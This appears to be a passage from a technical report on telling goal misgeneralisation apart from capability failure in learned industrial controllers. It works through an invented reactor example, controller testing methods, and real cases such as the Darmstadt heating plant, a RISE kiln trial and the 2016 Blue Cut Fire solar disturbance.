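The outcome has to be one that a competent controller could bring about and that an incompetent one would be unlikely to reach by accident. "The core passes 85 °C within an hour" is a poor choice, because it happens in both the steady run and the swinging run. The quotient would be close to 1 in both, although neither controller was trying to overheat the core. "The jacket stays within 1 °C of 70 °C for an hour" is a better choice, because the quotient would be close to 1 for the steady controller and close to 0 for the swinging one.

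### Systematic and random error

A wrong goal should push results in a consistent direction, while incompetence might scatter them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this idea to language models by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Most of the experiments in one study of error-incoherence gave a fixed model the same question at least 30 times. The models included several that were current in 2025, and the tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often not on the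 hardest ones.

The researchers predict that when capable AI fails on complex tasks, the failures will tend to look more like "industrial accidents" than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They use the phrase as a comparison and did not study any industrial systems.

The reactor runs seem to fit the formula. The steady run's average penalty of 64 is all bias, since the core is always 8 °C too hot. In the swinging run, the error in the average core temperature accounts for 2.25 of the average penalty of 21, so the other 18.75 is variance and the error-incoherence is 89%.

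But these figures measure variation over time within one run, whereas Hägele and colleagues measure variation between repeated attempts. An incident provides only one attempt. If the swinging controller and the plant contain no randomness, rerunning the incident from the same starting point would produce the same swings. The variance between attempts would be zero, so the method would classify an incompetent controller's error as entirely systematic.

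A controller can also err consistently without pursuing a wrong goal. The two-weight controller that cut the coolant as the core heated up would drive the core to the interlock every time, through incompetence. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a departure from the training objective and an error in the objective, so a misspecified reward would raise it too. To use their measure on an incident, an investigator would need to rerun the incident in simulation many times, with slightly different starting temperatures and sensor noise. A stable goal would be less likely if the results varied widely, but if they varied little, the investigator would still have to compare possible goals and faults to find out why the controller kept making the same error.

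## Testing the controller after the incident

Some explanations predict the same commands in every condition the log covers, so telling them apart requires testing the controller in new conditions. An investigator who has the controller's weights can do this without touching the plant by running a frozen copy (one that no longer learns) in a plant simulator. The four steps below follow from the two definitions and from experiments on simulated agents, but the reactor results are invented.

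| Step | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feed the copy the logged inputs | Its commands match the log | The copy behaves like the controller that ran |
| | Its commands differ | The weights, memory or inputs are wrong, and testing should stop until they are right |
| 2. Vary core and jacket temperature independently | It consistently corrects one of them | It probably regulates that temperature |
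| | Its corrections are erratic or go the wrong way | Evidence of capability failure |
| 3. Restore the changed plant conditions one at a time | The alarm stops when one condition is restored | The incident depended on that change |
| 4. Briefly tune a second copy on the intended task | It learns far faster than a new controller | It was capable of the intended goal |
| | It takes about as long as a new controller | Evidence of capability failure |

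### Replaying the incident

The investigator first feeds the recorded inputs to the copy of the controller in their original order and compares its commands with the logged ones. This step doesn't need a simulator. Tiny differences may come only from rounding. Larger ones need an explanation, such as the wrong version of the weights, a missing memory state, or a mask that changed the command before the historian stored it. If the policy chooses randomly among actions, the investigator compares frequencies instead. Actions to which the copy gives a 90% probability should appear in the log about 90% of the time.

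The investigator then connects the copy to the simulator, so that its commands affect the temperatures it reads next. If the core again settles near 88 °C, the simulated incident is close enough to the real one to experiment on. If the copy matched the log but the simulated core stays at 80 °C, the discrepancy probably comes from the simulator.

### Separating the core from the jacket

The core and jacket temperatures are physically linked in the plant, but testers can give a frozen copy of the controller any pair of readings. Two trials are enough for the two-weight controller. Both start from readings of 80 °C for the core and 70 °C for the jacket, at which the controller leaves the flow unchanged. One trial raises the core reading by 4 °C, and the other raises the jacket reading by the same amount.

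| Weight on core, weight on jacket | Only the core reading rises | Only the jacket reading rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | Adds 8 litres per minute | No change |
| 1, 1 | Adds 4 | Adds 4 |
| 0, 2 | No change | Adds 8 |
| −10, 12 | Cuts 40 | Adds 48 |

If both readings rise by 4 °C together, as they did in training, all four controllers add 8 litres per minute. The differences between the controllers appear only when the readings change separately.

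A neural network's sensitivity to each reading can vary with the readings themselves, so two trials aren't enough. The investigator can try a few hundred pairs of readings and map where the copy switches from adding coolant to cutting it. The switch comes at a jacket temperature of 70 °C, whatever the core reading, if the copy regulates the jacket, and at a core temperature of 80 °C if it regulates the core. Pairs that no recipe could produce, such as a jacket hotter than the core while the reaction is releasing heat, deserve little weight, because erratic commands there would never matter.

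Such a map shows only the controller's first response. To see where the temperatures settle, the investigator has to run the copy in the simulator with different rates of heat release. If the controller holds the jacket at 70 °C, gaps of 5, 10, 14 and 18 °C between core and jacket leave the core at 75, 80, 84 and 88 °C. The results show which variable the controller regulates, but not whether it has a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

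### Restoring the plant one change at a time

Suppose three things differed from training on the day of the incident. The plant was running the new recipe, the cooling water was at 34 °C instead of 30 °C, and a technician had moved the jacket sensor, which now read 2 °C low. A controller that holds the jacket reading at 70 °C would keep the real jacket at 72 °C and the core at 90 °C.

| Condition restored | Core settles at |
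|---|---|
| None | 90 °C |
| Cooling water | 90 °C |
| Jacket sensor | 88 °C |
| Recipe | 82 °C |

Only restoring the recipe brings the core below the 85 °C alarm. The sensor added 2 °C, and the water made no difference.

Wibowo and colleagues knew the source of each shift in their experiments because they had made the change themselves. An investigator using a simulator has the same advantage.

Restoring conditions one at a time can mislead if either of two changes was enough to set off the alarm. The alarm would keep sounding whichever change the investigator reversed, so both would look harmless. It is therefore worth also starting from training conditions and introducing one change at a time. Neither test identifies the type of failure, since the new recipe triggers both the swinging run and the steady one.

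### Tuning a copy

The last step applies Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which requires that the controller can be tuned quickly to do the task but sets no threshold for how quickly. The investigator uses the correct reward to train a copy of the controller from the incident and a new controller of the same design with random starting weights. Both use the same training method and must reach a standard fixed in advance, such as an average penalty below 1 point per step.

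Suppose the tuned copy reaches the target performance in 3,000 steps and the new controller takes 150,000. That 50-fold difference is good evidence that the copy already had most of the skill it needed. If the copy had taken 120,000 steps, the tuning would have taught it the task almost from the beginning, and the incident would count as a capability failure. Results in between are a matter of judgement, so the report should give the ratio as well as the verdict.

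How much a copy recovers matters as well as how fast. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate damage from a shift separately from the recovery, and they record both how long the recovery takes and how much performance returns. A copy that improves quickly but levels off with the core at 84 °C has not learned the intended task.

The training should include both recipes, and each controller needs several runs because learning speed depends partly on chance. Even then, slow tuning is weaker evidence than fast tuning. In Brown and Young's mazes, an earlier goal sometimes interfered with learning a later one, and a competent controller with a persistent jacket-temperature goal might be slow to retrain for the same reason. The test is also uninformative for a controller as simple as the two-weight one, because a new controller would learn the task almost at once.

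### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers devised a test for finding out what a system is acting to keep steady. He argued that people and animals act to control what they perceive, and he wanted to identify those perceptions. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) reprints an account of the test that he published in *Science* in 1973.

The tester guesses which variable the system controls, then applies a small disturbance that should change it. The tester uses physics to calculate how much the variable would change if the system did nothing, and divides the observed change by this expected change. A ratio near 1 means nothing opposed the disturbance, and a ratio far below 1 means something cancelled most of it. The tester then revises the guess and repeats the test until the ratio is as small as possible.

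For the reactor, a 10% cut in heat release is a better test disturbance than warmer cooling water. Warmer water would raise the core and jacket temperatures by the same amount, so a controller that held either one steady would protect both. The cut in heat release also narrows the gap between them, from 18 °C to 16.2 °C, so holding one steady would let the other change.

If the coolant flow stayed fixed during the steady run, this cut would lower the jacket from 70 to 66 °C and the core from 88 to 82.2 °C. The controller instead reduces the flow until the jacket is back at 70 °C, which leaves the core at 86.2 °C. The ratio of the actual drop to the fixed-flow drop is 0 ÷ 4 = 0 for the jacket and 1.8 ÷ 5.8 = 0.31 for the core. The table gives the ratios for other controllers under the same recipe, each starting from its own settled temperatures.

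| Controller | Core | Jacket | Average of core and jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the jacket | 0.31 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Equal weights | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0 |
| All weight on the core | 0 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Output stuck | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A negative ratio means that the variable moved the opposite way from the prediction.)

The equal-weight controller shows why Powers recommended revising the guess. It is perfectly competent at holding the average of the two temperatures at 75 °C, but it holds neither temperature steady. A tester who tested only whether it could control each temperature might conclude that it was partly competent at both.

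The ratio will rarely be exactly zero outside an invented example. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, relates it to the loop gain, which measures how strongly the system's response feeds back to oppose an error. With a gain of strength G, the fraction of the disturbance that remains is

1 / (1 + G).

He tested people who used a control stick to hold a cursor still on a screen while a computer pushed it about at random. Their gain was typically at least 30, so about 3% of the disturbance remained.

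In another of Powers's experiments, one stick moved four cursors at once, and each cursor also had its own random disturbance. The volunteer chose one cursor to hold still. Powers identified that cursor by comparing how much each one moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the disturbances were unrelated. The stability score he used for this comparison is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for a stabilised one. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. An investigator could make the same comparison using a plant log that contains enough natural disturbances.

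These experiments also show that the variable that correlates best with a controller's commands may not be the one it controls. The stick's position usually had a correlation below 0.1 with the cursor the volunteer was controlling, but above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the volunteer couldn't see. Good control removes almost all the variation from the controlled variable, so there is little left to correlate with the commands. In the reactor, an investigator looking for correlations might therefore pick out the cooling-water temperature and dismiss the jacket.

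Powers's final check is whether the system can sense the variable it seems to control. When he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the volunteer lost control of it, while covering the other cursors had no effect. Investigators can run an equivalent check on the reactor controller by freezing one input at a time in the simulator. If freezing the jacket reading stops the corrections and freezing the core reading changes nothing, the controller is relying on the jacket reading.

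Powers's evidence comes from people, but the logic applies to anything that corrects errors. The test assumes that the system settles after a disturbance, so a controller that swings the valve back and forth would probably fail it for every candidate variable. A competent controller would probably fail too if its valve had reached its limit, or if it regulated a variable nobody had thought to try.

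### The critic and the policy can disagree

If the engineers kept the critic, they could look up which situations it values most, but an experiment with the coin game suggests that this shortcut is unreliable. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. It assigned much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned a proxy too.

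The policy, however, had learned a different proxy from the critic's. In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic's value was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. A policy that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or come back, but every time the agent reached the wall, it carried on towards places that the critic valued less. The proxies differed even though the two networks shared the layers that processed the image and training had used the critic's estimates to improve the policy.

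An investigator who had only the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter, but wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. The opposite error is also possible in a plant, where a critic that correctly penalised a hot core could make the controller look sounder than it was. Investigators can use the critic to choose which variables to test, but they have to base their conclusion on how the policy responds.

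### Reading the policy itself

Some policies are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to act as the policy. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one input, to choose an action. If a reactor controller's tree tested only whether the jacket was above 70 °C, an investigator could see from the tree that the controller was using jacket temperature as a proxy.

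Marton's case study, which also appears in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses a small simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava never moved during training, and the agent solved the task consistently. The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, but had not learned how to get around lava. Marton predicted from this that the agent would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when he moved the goal or the lava. After he retrained it with varied layouts, it learned to recognise the goal and walk into it.

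Marton's label of goal misgeneralisation is doubtful here. An agent that can't get around lava seems to lack something the intended goal requires, which would make this a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. The tree was still useful because it revealed the faulty rule before the agent failed.

Most learned controllers are neural networks, which nobody can read this way. Engineers can instead train a tree to imitate the network, a method called distillation, but the imitation can be poor. On a simulated pendulum, where higher scores are better, Marton's neural network scored −191 and the larger of two trees distilled from it scored −854. An investigator who read that tree would be studying a different and much worse controller. The SYMPOL tree, which he trained directly, scored −323, but training a new tree does not help investigators read a network already in service.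 Marton also cautions that SYMPOL may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships, as most tasks in a plant are.

Another option is an attribution map, which shows how strongly each input affects a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for the coin game's critic. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers often couldn't tell whether an object raised or lowered the critic's value estimate. Saws that should have lowered it sometimes seemed to raise it. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still have mattered somewhat. For large networks, a distilled tree or an attribution map can suggest what to vary in the second step of the procedure but can't replace that step.

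### When the simulator is wrong

The main weakness of this approach is that the simulator may be wrong in the conditions that caused the incident. Engineers usually build and adjust a simulator with data from normal operation, which often doesn't cover the conditions of an incident. The simulator may even have caused the problem. If it assumed a 10 °C gap between core and jacket for every recipe, the two goals would have been identical throughout the controller's training. Rerunning the incident in that simulator would give a core at 80 °C and no alarm, and the controller would appear sound.

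Engineers can test the simulator without the controller by feeding it the logged coolant flow and comparing the simulated temperatures with the measured ones. The faulty simulator would put the core at 80 °C when the plant measured 88 °C. The engineers could adjust the simulator to match that one measurement and still get the cause wrong, because a fouled vessel wall would also widen the gap between core and jacket to 18 °C, without any extra heat from the recipe. The new recipe would need 1.8 times the old coolant flow to hold the jacket at 70 °C, while a fouled wall would leave the required flow unchanged. It is therefore best to adjust the simulator on one part of the record and check it against several measurements from another part. The Darmstadt researchers, who ran the same controller in simulation and in their test plant, could make such comparisons directly.

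Some simulator error will remain, and its importance depends on the diagnosis. If the true gap could be anywhere from 16 to 20 °C, a controller that holds the jacket at 70 °C would leave the core between 86 and 90 °C, and the verdict would be the same across that range. Verdicts about instability are more sensitive to simulator error. In the winter example, each correction changed the temperature by 2.1 times the error, so the swings grew. If the simulator underestimated the coolant's effect by 10%, the figure would be about 1.9 and the simulated swings would die out. The investigator should repeat the tests across the plausible range of simulator settings and report any result that depends on the settings chosen.

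Replaying the logged inputs through the frozen copy and mapping its responses to pairs of temperatures avoid this problem, because neither test needs a model of the plant. These tests are therefore the most trustworthy part of the procedure, but they can't show where the temperatures would settle or whether the valve would swing.

A live test can fill part of that gap if the simulated runs were stable, but it should not recreate the incident. The plant could go back to the original recipe and cut the heat release by 20%, which would reduce the temperature difference between the core and the jacket from 10 °C to 8 °C. A controller that regulates the jacket would let the core fall to 78 °C, while one that regulates the core would keep it at 80 °C. The investigator should write down both predictions beforehand and make sure the thermometers can reliably detect a 2 °C difference.

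Both outcomes are well below the alarm, but the test still needs firm limits. For example, the fallback controller could take over if the core left the range from 76 to 83 °C, if the coolant flow began to swing, or if an agreed time ran out. The interlock would stay active, and an operator would watch throughout. Process engineers have to approve the lower limit as carefully as the upper one, because in some reactions a cool core lets unreacted material build up and release its heat later. A core that settled at 78 °C would be strong evidence that the controller regulates the jacket under familiar conditions. Investigators would still need the log and the simulator to find out how the controller behaves with the core at 88 °C.

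## What records from real plants and industrial trials show

Published records of learned controllers in real plants are much less detailed than the logs of the invented reactor. The most detailed comes from the test plant at Darmstadt, where a learned controller did clearly worse than it had in simulation. A trial of AI agents in a simulated timber kiln and a power-grid disturbance that involved no learning are useful for comparison. The records from operating plants are mainly successes that Yokogawa reports. These accounts attribute no harm to goal misgeneralisation, but they also don't describe any test for it.

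### A learned controller in the Darmstadt test plant

The Darmstadt heating network has a gas boiler, two generators that produce heat and electricity together, and two heat stores. The controller can charge and discharge one store. The other is a passive buffer tank between the machines that make the heat and the processes that use it. The main requirement is that the top of the buffer tank reaches 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the building needs heat. Lademann and colleagues compare the learned controller with the plant's usual rule-based control over 90 simulated days and three days in the plant.

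| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Plant, rules | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Wear, as generator runtime (hours; longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
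| Summed reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |
| Reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

(A difference of 1 K is the same as 1 °C. The last row is the summed reward divided by the number of days.)

In simulation, the learned controller outperformed the rule-based controller on everything except wear, and its operating costs were 18% lower. In the plant, its operating costs were 4% higher and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Its relative performance generally declined, but not on wear, where its generator runtime nearly matched that of the rule-based controller.

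Neither the constant storage switching nor the idle second generator made use of changing electricity prices, and both had already appeared in simulation. Of the causes Lademann and colleagues suggest, the missing forecasts limited the controller's capability, while reward weights that undervalued long-term savings would be reward misspecification. The discount factor also gave too little weight to the future. With a decision every three minutes, a saving 12 hours away is 240 steps ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99 (an invented value), it would count for 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, of the same saving now.

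None of these explanations involves a goal that diverged from the intended one after a shift. But behaviour that was harmless in simulation can still do damage in the plant. Leaving the second generator off mattered little in simulation, where the tank was only 0.9 K short. In the plant the tank was 3.5 K short, and the second generator could have heated it. If the real network loses more heat than the simulated one, the same behaviour would leave the tank colder. That is a conjecture, but finding the behaviour in simulation doesn't rule it out as a cause of the shortfall.

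### Which diagnosis fits the shortfall

The controller scored −297 on its own reward in the plant, much worse than the rules' −95, so it was probably not gaming that reward. It also cost more to run, so it wasn't letting the tank run colder to save money either.

The two plant runs started with different amounts of stored heat, so their summed rewards are not strictly comparable. As a rough example with invented numbers, if the learned controller began with a tank 20 K too cold and took six hours to warm it at a steady rate, the average shortfall over that time would be 10 K. That would add about 0.8 K to a three-day average. The gap between the two controllers was 2.4 K, so a cold start would have to be much worse than this to explain all of it.

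Equipment limits are also an unlikely cause. The researchers controlled the production schedule and heat demand in both plant runs, and the rules kept the shortfall to 1.1 K with the same machines. The learned controller's possible actions were derived from the rules, so the actions it needed were probably available. The missing forecasts are a poor explanation for the cold tank too, since the rules presumably worked without them.

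If this was goal misgeneralisation, the controller should have competently held some other quantity at its training value. Energy efficiency was the only published measure that stayed about the same, at 72.1% in simulation and 72.4% in the plant. It doesn't look like a pursued goal, because the rules reached 74.7% in the plant, and a controller that was good at pursuing efficiency should have done better than 72.4%. Emissions don't look like a pursued goal either. The controller's emissions were lower than those of the rules, but that advantage shrank from 9% in simulation to about 1% in the plant.

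The evidence therefore modestly favours capability failure. The controller had learned how a simulated network responds, and only part of that skill carried over. Lademann and colleagues also think the simulated performance did not fully transfer.

The simulator had known errors. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared an earlier version with the plant over 24 hours and found that it underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. For the later deployment, the errors over two days were 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. These checks compared energy totals, which can be right even if the tank is cold at the wrong times. The earlier check also ran under conventional control, so it did not test the simulator under the constant switching typical of the learned controller. During the later calibration,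 several of the simulator's parameters reached the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that errors remained in the model or the measurements.

The published averages do not rule out that the controller learned a proxy inside the tank. Suppose, as an invented example, that the top of the simulated tank was always 5 K hotter than the middle, and the controller learned to hold the middle at 65 °C, which kept the top at 70 °C. If the water in the real tank mixes more and the difference shrinks to 2 K, the top settles at 67 °C. It would then be 3 K short, close to the measured figure, even though the controller held the middle at exactly 65 °C.

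### Data that could settle the Darmstadt case

Some of the evidence needed to test this is public. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released results from the simulated and real experiments under an open licence to supplement a longer benchmarking paper. The dataset's guide, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, lists separate files from the controller and from a monitoring script that sampled every 60 seconds. That gives three samples per decision, enough to follow a slow heating network.

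An investigator could begin by simulating the same three days from the plant run's starting temperatures. The 0.9 K figure comes from 90 simulated days, so the choice of days may explain part of the difference. If the simulated tank were also 3.5 K short over those three days, the move from simulator to plant would not explain the shortfall.

If the simulated tank stayed warm, the next step would be to plot the three temperatures measured in the buffer tank. Goal misgeneralisation would be more likely if the middle temperature stayed at its simulated value while the top ran cold, especially if the controller kept returning the middle to that value after disturbances. Capability failure would be more likely if all three temperatures wandered, or fell after each surge in demand. The plot would also show whether the tank was always slightly cold or occasionally very cold, which the single figure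 of 3.5 K does not show.

The guide lists no run by the rule-based controller, so the dataset lacks the most useful comparison. It does list model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the network, and market-based control, in which software agents bid for heat. Plant runs under these two strategies could help show what the equipment was able to achieve.

The three days contain 1,440 decisions, but they all belong to one run with one starting state. The diagnosis would be much firmer with several runs from similar starting temperatures, the controller's weights, and a record of any fallback interventions. The researchers trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method, so training also produced a critic that they could have kept.

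### AI agents and a drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE put AI agents in charge of monitoring a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents had to diagnose faults and could request actions within preset limits. During the trial, a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values. None of the AI models identified the fault, the simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm sounded.

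The immediate cause was a sensor fault, but the agents' job included finding such faults, so their failure also needs a diagnosis. Capability failure fits best, because a gradual drift is hard to notice when each reading looks much like the last. In an invented example, if the sensor drifts by 0.2 percentage points of moisture a day and its readings normally vary by 0.5, no single reading stands out, but the error reaches 3 points after 15 days. Weighing the timber would reveal the error, because wet wood is heavier.

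The repair depends partly on whether the agents had access to anything like those weights. They either failed to use information they had or lacked information the task required, and both are capability failures under Shah and colleagues' definition. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator at RISE, stresses the second possibility, arguing that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

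A wrong goal could have caused the same damage. An agent that aimed to keep the moisture reading on target, whatever the true moisture, would also have let the timber spoil. To check this, testers could tell the agents that the sensor is 3 points out and give them the timber weights. An agent whose goal was undamaged timber would switch to the weights, while one that pursued the reading would keep following the sensor. Elektroniktidningen reports no such test. It also describes no training on kilns, so there may be no training reward or training conditions with which to apply the definition of goal misgeneralisation.

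RISE is working on a partial remedy that adds descriptions to industrial data of what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and its plausible values. An agent needs this context because a temperature of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. These descriptions would probably help less with slow drift, because a drifting sensor can stay within its plausible range for a long time.

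The magazine's account omits the models' names, how often RISE repeated the trial, and whether an ordinary drift alarm would have caught the fault. The trial is part of a project that runs until April 2029 and may produce stronger evidence. Vinnova, which funds the project, describes plans for verification in real pilot environments in *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

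### The Blue Cut Fire: a false measurement and an unsuitable rule

A disturbance on the Californian power grid shows how investigators can separate a false measurement from an unsuitable rule. It involved inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. The inverters did not learn; they followed limits that engineers had set. The account comes from the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America.

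On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 line faults. Protective equipment cleared all of them normally, typically in about a twentieth of a second. But after the fault at 11:45, solar plants stopped supplying 1,178 MW. They had shut down or paused in response to what their inverters measured, although the fault had not disconnected any of them.

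| Output lost | What the inverters detected | What they did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 MW | A frequency of 57 Hz or less, which was false | Shut down for about five minutes or more | The fault distorted the voltage wave that they used to measure frequency |
| About 450 MW | A voltage below their operating limit, which was true | Paused output but stayed connected | Their settings required it |
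| About 100 MW | Too much current on the solar-panel side | Shut down after starting to pause | Not determined |

(The estimates are rounded and add up to slightly more than the recorded total.)

The frequency reading was wrong, since the grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters were set to shut down within 10 milliseconds, but one full wave of 60 Hz power takes 16.7 milliseconds, so they were acting on only part of a distorted wave. The manufacturers recommended adding a delay to let the distortion pass.

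Even here the rule was partly at fault, because the same false reading would have done no harm if the rule had included a longer delay before shutdown. A reliability standard listed an instantaneous shutdown at 57 Hz, and many manufacturers believed it required this. NERC recommended reviewing the standard to make clear that it permits but does not require a shutdown at that frequency.

The 450 MW group of inverters measured the voltage correctly, so better sensors would not have prevented the pause. Like most inverters installed at the time, they paused whenever the voltage left the range from 90% to 110% of its normal value. This rule was unsuitable for a grid with so much solar power, because many plants paused at once when the grid needed their output. NERC recommended that inverters that pause begin restoring output within five seconds, and that NERC review whether to allow the pause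 at all.

Recovery times offered another way to tell the groups apart. Paused inverters typically restart within a second of the voltage returning to normal and then increase their output gradually, which took about two minutes on this occasion. Inverters that have shut down usually wait five minutes before restarting. Three plants did not restore 400 MW until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to cut output. An investigator who missed those orders could have wrongly blamed the inverters for that loss.

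The investigators could also find out which limits the inverters had been given, with help that an outsider would lack. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists data from 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers, and manufacturers' representatives sat on the task force. For a neural network, the investigator has to infer the equivalent of these limits from its behaviour.

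The false frequency corresponds to a sensor fault, and the voltage pause is closest to a misspecified reward, since the inverters followed unsuitable instructions. Neither was goal misgeneralisation, because nobody had trained these inverters and so they had no learned goal.

A learned controller could have produced the same record as the voltage pause for a different reason. If it had trained only on grids where every voltage dip meant damage nearby, pausing would always have been right during training. On a grid where most dips are harmless, it might keep pausing even though staying on would earn more reward. Its power output would look the same as the 450 MW group's, so an investigator would need the training history and the reward as well as the plant log to tell the two cases apart.

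NERC did not assign a cause to the last 100 MW while the manufacturers continued to investigate. That is better practice than forcing an unexplained remainder into a known category.

### Why missing reports prove little

The solar case also shows how easily failures can go uncounted. The utility and the grid operator learned that inverters could behave this way only after the large loss on 16 August. They then identified 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. The smallest involved only 30 MW. NERC warns that there may have been others, because the utility's monitoring system sampled only about every four seconds and a pause can be shorter than that. The problem continued after the diagnosis was published. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes another widespread loss of solar output, in Utah in April 2023.

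Goal misgeneralisation is much harder to count than lost megawatts. Operators might record "controller malfunction, switched to manual" and close the case without finding out which goal the controller was pursuing. If a fallback controller prevents damage, there may be no incident report.

Accounts from operating plants mostly report successes. Engineer Live's *AI agency* gives preliminary results from the Fadhili gas plant, where Yokogawa's learned controllers cut steam and solvent use by 10–15% and power use by about 5%, with fewer manual interventions and the plant's interlocks still in place. The article also claims that the controllers can adapt to situations that weren't in their training, but it gives no test results of this. An investigator would want to know how often operators still took over, and under what conditions.

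SA Instrumentation & Control's *AI takes control of chemical plant for 35 days* (2022) describes an earlier field test in which a Yokogawa controller ran a distillation column for 840 hours at a plant of the Japanese rubber maker JSR. According to the article, which gives the companies' account, all the product met the required standard despite weather that could disturb the column.

Even if that record is complete, 35 days without a failure puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. If failures occurred at random at an average of three per 35 days, the test would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% level, the test therefore cannot rule out an average of one failure about every 12 days. Even this limit may not hold for goal misgeneralisation, because the failure appears only when the proxy and the intended goal require different actions.

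The small number of learned controllers in service would keep reports rare in any case. Suppose that 20 are running, that each meets one change in operating conditions a year where the intended goal and the goal it learned could require different actions, and that 5% of those changes lead to goal misgeneralisation. That makes one incident a year, and if investigators correctly diagnose and publish one in ten, the public would hear of one case per decade. These numbers are invented, but they show that a failure rate of 5% per change, which most plant owners would find alarming, could produce almost no public reports.

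## How the diagnosis changes the safeguards

Because few cases have been published, a plant's owner usually has to choose a repair after an incident before the diagnosis is certain. A repair that restores the controller's lost skill can leave a wrong goal unchanged. The table shows how common remedies apply to the invented reactor.

| Remedy | If the controller lost capability | If it holds the jacket at 70 °C |
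|---|---|---|
| Train with more cooling-water temperatures | Corrections settle in winter as well as summer | No effect, because both goals still score the same |
| Train with more recipes | Helps if an unfamiliar pair of temperatures caused the swings | Penalises the jacket goal, because the gap now varies |
| Improve the plant model | Predictions become more accurate | The controller may hold the wrong temperature more exactly |
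| Narrow the operating range | Keeps the controller out of conditions it cannot handle | Works only if the range excludes recipes that change the gap |
| Hand over when inputs look unfamiliar | Works if the detector responds in time | The detector may never respond |
| Hand over when an independent sensor shows the core off target | Works | Works |

Training on more recipes could fix either failure, but the two call for different recipes. To restore capability, the added recipes have to resemble the conditions the plant will meet. Correcting a goal requires recipes on which a controller pursuing the proxy scores badly, even if the plant will never run them.

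### Restoring lost capability

In the winter example, the controller's corrections were 1.4 times as large as needed with summer cooling water at 30 °C and 2.1 times as large with winter water at 10 °C. The winter swings grew because each correction overshot by more than the original error. Training in both seasons would favour smaller corrections. If each one were 0.7 times the size needed in summer, it would be 1.05 times the size needed in winter. One correction would then reduce an error of 5 °C to 1.5 °C in summer and −0.25 °C in winter.

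Engineers who can't retrain the controller immediately can narrow its operating range. If it runs only when the water is at 20 °C or above, its original corrections are at most 1.75 times the size needed, so the swings die out.

Neither measure would affect a controller that holds the jacket at 70 °C, because the water temperature does not change the gap between core and jacket.

A third option is to hand over to a controller that doesn't depend on the training conditions. Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had learned to push a block across a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0. They then added patches with coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and the learned policy lost contact with the block in the 1.5 patch. The alternative controller used extremum seeking, which adds small oscillations to each command, measures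 how performance responds, and gradually adjusts the commands to improve it. Used alone, it pushed the block off the table because it never found a useful first direction. When the learned policy made contact and extremum seeking took over from there, the block reached its target without retraining.

That design handed over control at first contact, whether or not the friction was unfamiliar, and could not return it to the learned policy if the gripper lost the block. But extremum seeking has an advantage in both kinds of failure, because it works on the measured distance to the target and not on a goal taken from the learned policy. The reactor's PID fallback has the same advantage because it acts on the core temperature. Either method could correct a wrong goal, but only if something triggers the handover.

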